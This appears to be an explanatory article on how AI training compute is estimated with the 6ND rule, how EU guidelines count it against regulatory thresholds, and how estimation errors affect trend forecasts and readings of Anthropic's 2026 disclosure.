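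The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may also depend on the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares different ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. More pretraining helped most when compute was limited, but its benefits diminished. A model this small is weak evidence about frontier models, and the Olmo and DeepSeek figures come from developers with far smaller budgets than the largest US companies. Still, the range is wide enough that an estimate based only on pretraining tokens could now miss a substantial part of the compute.

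Producing synthetic data can take as much energy as training. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on an AMD-based supercomputer to generate and filter data for Olmo 3. These hours aren't comparable with H100 hours, but Morrison and colleagues' emissions estimates imply this work took about as much energy as all the final training runs combined.

### What the EU guidelines count

The rule entered official guidance in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They interpret the AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission added a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate text or speech,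 or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

An annex explains how to estimate compute. For "some dense large language models", it gives C ≈ 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters. It has no formula for mixture-of-experts models, so their developers must use its general method, multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each pass. The restriction to dense models matters because using total parameters would put DeepSeek-V3 over the upper threshold.

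Developers may instead use GPU time. Either way, they should believe that their estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. 6ND omits attention, but the resulting error is within this margin for both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The error from guessing utilisation may be larger. In one of the annex's examples, an image model trained for 200,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10²³ FLOP, right at the lower threshold. At 30% utilisation, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

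In another example, whether a model falls above or below the lower threshold depends on whether repeated data is counted. A language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs processes about 10 trillion tokens in all. This gives roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold. Counting each token once would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

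The Commission defines training compute differently for each threshold. For the lower threshold, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the upper threshold, it counts nearly all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning separately, but its general rule for the upper threshold and its treatment of generated data cover the answers a model generates during training.

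In a study that the JRC published without adopting its conclusions, Erben and colleagues propose a different test for the upper threshold. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Computation | Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
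| Answers written during the model's own reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Reusable synthetic data, kept private | Counted, including discarded samples | Excluded |
| Reusable synthetic data, made public | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training a separate reward or teacher model | Excluded | Excluded, unless the models train each other |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |
| Existing models combined into a mixture of experts | Add the compute of all of them | Use the largest model's compute |

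The Commission also excludes safety testing. It excludes recalculating activations to save memory as well, so the correct base figure is 6ND even when the chips perform 8ND. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless a regulator asks for it.

The two ways of counting combined models could give totals that differ tenfold. If a developer built a mixture of experts from ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Commission's total would start at 10²⁶ FLOP, while the total proposed by Erben and colleagues would start at 10²⁵. They argue that combining models adds less capability than one would expect from the summed compute, but admit that their approach could let a developer hide compute by adding many slightly smaller models to a large one.

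### The disagreement over synthetic data

Erben and colleagues want to exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data because developers can store the data, sell it or use it to train several models, as they can with any other dataset. They argue that a regulator would struggle to tell which model generated it, and they object to treating a company that generates data itself differently from one that buys it. They also argue that the compute behind each sample varies too much to measure consistently, since developers discard different proportions of what they generate.

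This position is hard to reconcile with the AI Act. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that cumulative compute includes. The Commission follows the recital and requires developers to count rejected samples too. It gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, which is the one-in-ten case that uses 26N FLOP per trained token.

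The choice could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that 6ND gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but all the training text is private synthetic data, and a generator of the same size as the model produced ten tokens for every one kept. The Commission's total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If synthetic text made up only a tenth of the training tokens, the total would still be a third higher than 6ND gives, slightly more than the permitted error.

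The measurement objection seems weak for data that a developer generates itself, because the developer can record the total number of tokens generated without tracking how many it rejects for each sample. The objection is stronger for purchased data, because the buyer may not know what the seller discarded. Under the Commission's exemption for public data, two developers could also do identical work and report different totals because one published its dataset. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

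### The test in footnote 13

The annex limits 6PD to "large" models, which its footnote 13 defines as models whose number of parameters is significantly larger than a twelfth of the context length. This is meant to ensure that the compute used for attention is negligible. But in the paper the footnote cites, Kaplan and colleagues compare a twelfth of the context length with the model's width. The footnote's use of the number of parameters instead is probably a mistake.

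Consider a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, trained entirely on sequences of a million tokens. A twelfth of the context is about 83,000. The number of parameters is 84,000 times larger, so the model easily passes the footnote's test. The width is 20 times too small, so it fails the original one. The ratio of attention to the rest of the compute is

1,000,000 / (12 × 4,096) ≈ 20

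The true total would be about 21 times 6PD, so the formula would miss 95% of the compute. In practice the footnote's test excludes nothing, because this model would pass it at any context length well short of 84 billion tokens.

The ratio grows in proportion to the context, so at this width attention would reach 30% of 6PD at about 15,000 tokens. Beyond that average length, the formula alone would no longer meet the Commission's accuracy requirement. Developers still do most pretraining on shorter texts, so the mistake probably affects few models today. It would matter more for a narrow model trained mainly on long documents or long chains of reasoning. In May 2026, the official web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 text. Replacing "number of parameters" with "width"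 would fix the footnote, although "significantly larger" would still need a number to guarantee an error below 30%. For a standard transformer, the width would have to be at least 3.3 times a twelfth of the context.

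## Use in compute trends and timeline forecasts, 2022 to December 2026

The compute used to train notable models has grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, so a researcher fitting a trend can accept much larger errors than a regulator, who may need an estimate accurate to within 30% to check one model against a threshold.

That figure comes from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the first large study to apply both estimation methods to the history of the field. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated training compute for 123 milestone systems, then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. The table compares their results with OpenAI's from 2018.

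| Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| OpenAI's 2018 analysis | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |

The large-scale group starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and contains big-company models that used roughly a hundred times more compute than other models of their time. Sevilla and colleagues chose these models by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical cutoff. They warn that the group's slower growth might be noise because it contains only 16 models.

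"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" attributes its disagreement with OpenAI's doubling time to OpenAI's small sample, about 15 systems, and its use of a single trend. A trend line that starts with ordinary models and ends with very large ones is too steep. By contrast, Alex Lyzhov, who extended OpenAI's data to 2020, found a doubling time of more than two years, because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The choice of models changed the estimated doubling time far more than any plausible error in counting operations would.

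Epoch AI later found that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a factor of 4.6. At that rate, compute doubles every five and a half months, which is close to the 2022 figure for regular-scale models, so the slower growth among the largest models was probably noise or temporary.

### How errors carry into a slope

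Suppose that every estimate is off by an independent factor of 1.7, the largest gap Epoch AI's researchers found between their two methods. That is 0.23 orders of magnitude (OOM). The detailed results for regular-scale models from 2012 to 2022 rest on 72 models. If their dates are spread evenly over the ten years, the standard deviation of the dates is 2.9 years, and the errors give the slope a standard error of

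0.23 / (√72 × 2.9) ≈ 0.009 OOM per year

The slope is about 0.63 orders of magnitude per year, so the error is 1.5% of the slope and changes the 5.7-month doubling time by less than three days. Sevilla and colleagues give an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months for the doubling time. Nearly all of that width comes from real differences between models, which scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of more than an order of magnitude.

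For a single model, the same error matters more. At 4.6 times a year, a factor of 1.7 corresponds to

12 × log(1.7) / log(4.6) ≈ 4.2 months

of progress along the trend, or 4.0 to 4.6 months across Epoch AI's range of growth rates. An error of a factor of ten, which Epoch AI's "likely" label permits, is a year and a half.

Errors shared by all models affect the trend differently. For GPU-time estimates in the 2022 dataset, the researchers often assumed 10% utilisation, a third of the rate their own guide recommends for large language models. If the true rate was 30% throughout, those estimates are three times too low, which lowers the trend line but doesn't change its slope. If the true rate rose from 10% to 30% over the decade, the estimated slope is too shallow by 0.048 OOM per year. Correcting this in a dataset built entirely on such estimates would shorten the doubling time from 5.7 to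 5.3 months.

Uncounted reinforcement learning is an error of this growing kind. Imagine that it rises from 1% to 50% of total compute in two years while analysts count only pretraining. True compute then grows faster than measured compute by a factor of

√(0.99 / 0.50) ≈ 1.41 per year

If the measured growth rate were 4.6 times a year, the true rate would be 6.5, and training compute would double every 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. If the same omission were spread over ten years, the true rate would be only 4.9 times a year. The shares in this example are invented because the largest developers don't publish theirs, but adding more models to the dataset would not reduce the error.

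### From parameters to timelines

Forecasters often want the compute for a model that nobody has built, and so have neither N nor D. The usual way round this is to assume that the developer divides its budget efficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues' result implies roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, and substituting D = 20N into the rule gives

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

If D grows in proportion to N, doubling the estimate of N quadruples the estimate of C. Errors shrink when estimating N and D from C. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP implies about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, and quadrupling the budget only doubles both.

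Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, predates the figure of 20 but uses the same kind of reasoning. Cotra made six estimates, each anchored to biology, of the compute needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution.

Four of Cotra's estimates are products of model size and data. Three assume a neural network that needs about as much computation per second as a human brain, and the fourth takes its parameter count from the size of the human genome. For each, Cotra multiplies the compute for one second of the model's experience by the number of seconds in each training example, and then by the number of examples, which grows a little more slowly than the parameter count. The length of an example, called the horizon, is how long the model must act before it gets feedback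 on its performance. The horizon ranges from seconds to years, so it can change the estimate by many orders of magnitude, far more than a factor of six would.

The other two anchors use neither parameters nor training examples. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's estimated speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, by the roughly one billion seconds it takes to grow up, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, which gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra converts each of the six anchors into a date by forecasting when a developer could afford that much compute, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

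In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a timeline model that multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute". Capabilities in the model rise with effective compute. An error in the estimate of C can therefore be offset by an opposite error in the estimate of software efficiency. If analysts believe that a developer used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it used 10²⁶, they will attribute to compute a fourfold gain that came from better algorithms. Their estimate of effective compute for today's model stays the same, but their forecast changes because compute and algorithms may improve at different rates.

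### Counting future models above a threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass the compute levels that governments have written into rules. When they wrote, in April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶. Their forecasts for the end of 2028 are:

| Threshold | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
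| 10²⁵ FLOP, used in the EU AI Act | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, used in the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The paper starts from the total compute available for AI, which it projects to grow 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from an analysis of chip supply and investment, and 6.3, from past training runs, with three times as much weight on the first. The paper describes these weights as subjective. It assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold range of model size near the frontier received about ten times as much compute in total as the range below it, so each range held roughly the same number of models.

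Epoch AI based its forecast on investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs. In its median scenario, about 30 notable models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one), and more than 200 do by 2030. The two forecasts don't independently support each other, because both take the sizes of past models from Epoch AI's database, including any errors in its estimates.

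Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, while the number covered by a fixed threshold grows faster each year. A moving threshold also helps when compute has to be estimated, because the same models qualify even if every estimate is too high by the same factor.

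### When N and D are secret

The largest US developers no longer publish parameters or token counts for their best models. Outsiders can try to reconstruct the hardware instead. A calculation on the LessWrong forum, under *my picture of the present in ai*, does this for Mythos, an Anthropic model of 2026. It supposes that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 and devoted 300 megawatts to one training run, enough to power about 200,000 H100s. At 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each in 8-bit arithmetic, three months at 40% utilisation gives

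200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

None of the inputs was disclosed for this run. The estimate halves with 16-bit arithmetic, and also halving both the power and the time would reduce it to 1.6 × 10²⁶.

Another approach estimates compute from benchmark scores. An analyst fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses it to estimate the compute of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it. This needs no information about chips, but it assumes that the new developer turns compute into capability as efficiently as the older ones did. Better algorithms and more reinforcement learning both break that assumption and make the estimate too high.

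Inferring compute from benchmark scores can go badly wrong, as Anthropic's figures show. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about the company's disclosures, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279. It gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Anyone using a curve fitted to earlier models would attribute the whole rise to extra compute, although pretraining had not improved measurably.

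Using such an estimate as evidence that capability depends on compute is also circular, because the analyst assumed that relationship to make the estimate.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan was first author of the 2020 paper that introduced the 6ND rule. Its second author, Sam McCandlish, also an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media and added that many of the models had used far less.

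McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up post that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion of the news. That rules out the easiest way to reconcile the statement with the higher estimates, which would be a small pretraining run followed by a very large amount of reinforcement learning. It's less clear whether the figure includes compute used to generate synthetic data that Anthropic could reuse for other models. EU guidance would count that compute if the data stayed private.

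Earlier, in 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. In a correction reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Mollick said Anthropic had told him that the model was not in that class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The 2026 disclosure provides evidence about the inputs to public estimates, but hardly any about the 6ND formula. The public estimates were too high, whereas the formula's known omissions, such as attention and the generation of answers during reinforcement learning, all make its results too low. The error must therefore lie in the guesses of parameters, tokens or hardware.

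Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, replied to backslashN by revising exactly those guesses. Nesov had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, a higher ratio than 20 because these were assumed to be mixture-of-experts models. The new guess is 450 billion and 60. Applying the rule to both gives:

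- 6 × 120 × (650 × 10⁹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- 6 × 60 × (450 × 10⁹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate fell by a factor of four, although the parameter count fell by less than a third and the token ratio by half. Both versions have to be consistent with what Anthropic charges for the models and its likely profit margin. Nesov could make the smaller model fit by assuming that the chips run less efficiently when serving users. A ceiling on C can't determine the model's size, because it limits only the product of N and D.

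Another revision comes from a change in number format. Nesov had expected training a frontier model in 2027 to take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, but now expects 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit. By Nesov's figures, NVIDIA's Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, so the two runs would occupy about the same number of chips for about the same time. The fourfold drop in FLOP is therefore a poor guide to the change in the project's size.

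Nesov also points out that the word "most" allows exceptions. Mythos, the related Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement, so it doesn't refute the hardware estimate for Mythos. The statement also covers only released models. The strongest of three unreleased models scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model on sale.

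Even so, a bias shared by the newest estimates would distort measured trends. Suppose analysts measure growth of 4.6 times a year over two years, or 21-fold in all, but only the final estimates are four times too high. True growth would then be 5.3-fold, or 2.3 times a year. Similarly, if every future model used a quarter of the expected compute, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would reach any given level about 11 months later than forecast. Nobody has shown that other developers' models were overestimated to the same degree, so these figures illustrate the possible size of the effect and should not be used to correct the published forecasts.

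### Compute as a measure of capability

According to 机器之心's report on the post, Kaplan concludes that rapid algorithmic improvement has driven most of the growth in capabilities, and that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's abilities than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

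Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect every improvement in a model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Kaplan attributes such reversals to reinforcement learning, which takes place after the loss is measured.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If the share of such spending that went into a single training run was shrinking, an analyst who assumed it was fixed would have overestimated the run's size.

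The commenter backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner if frontier models need less compute than people thought. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a negotiated pause could not last as long.

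Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer techniques make training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. The starting figure is another guess, but the example shows why a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. After a second threefold improvement, matching the model would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.
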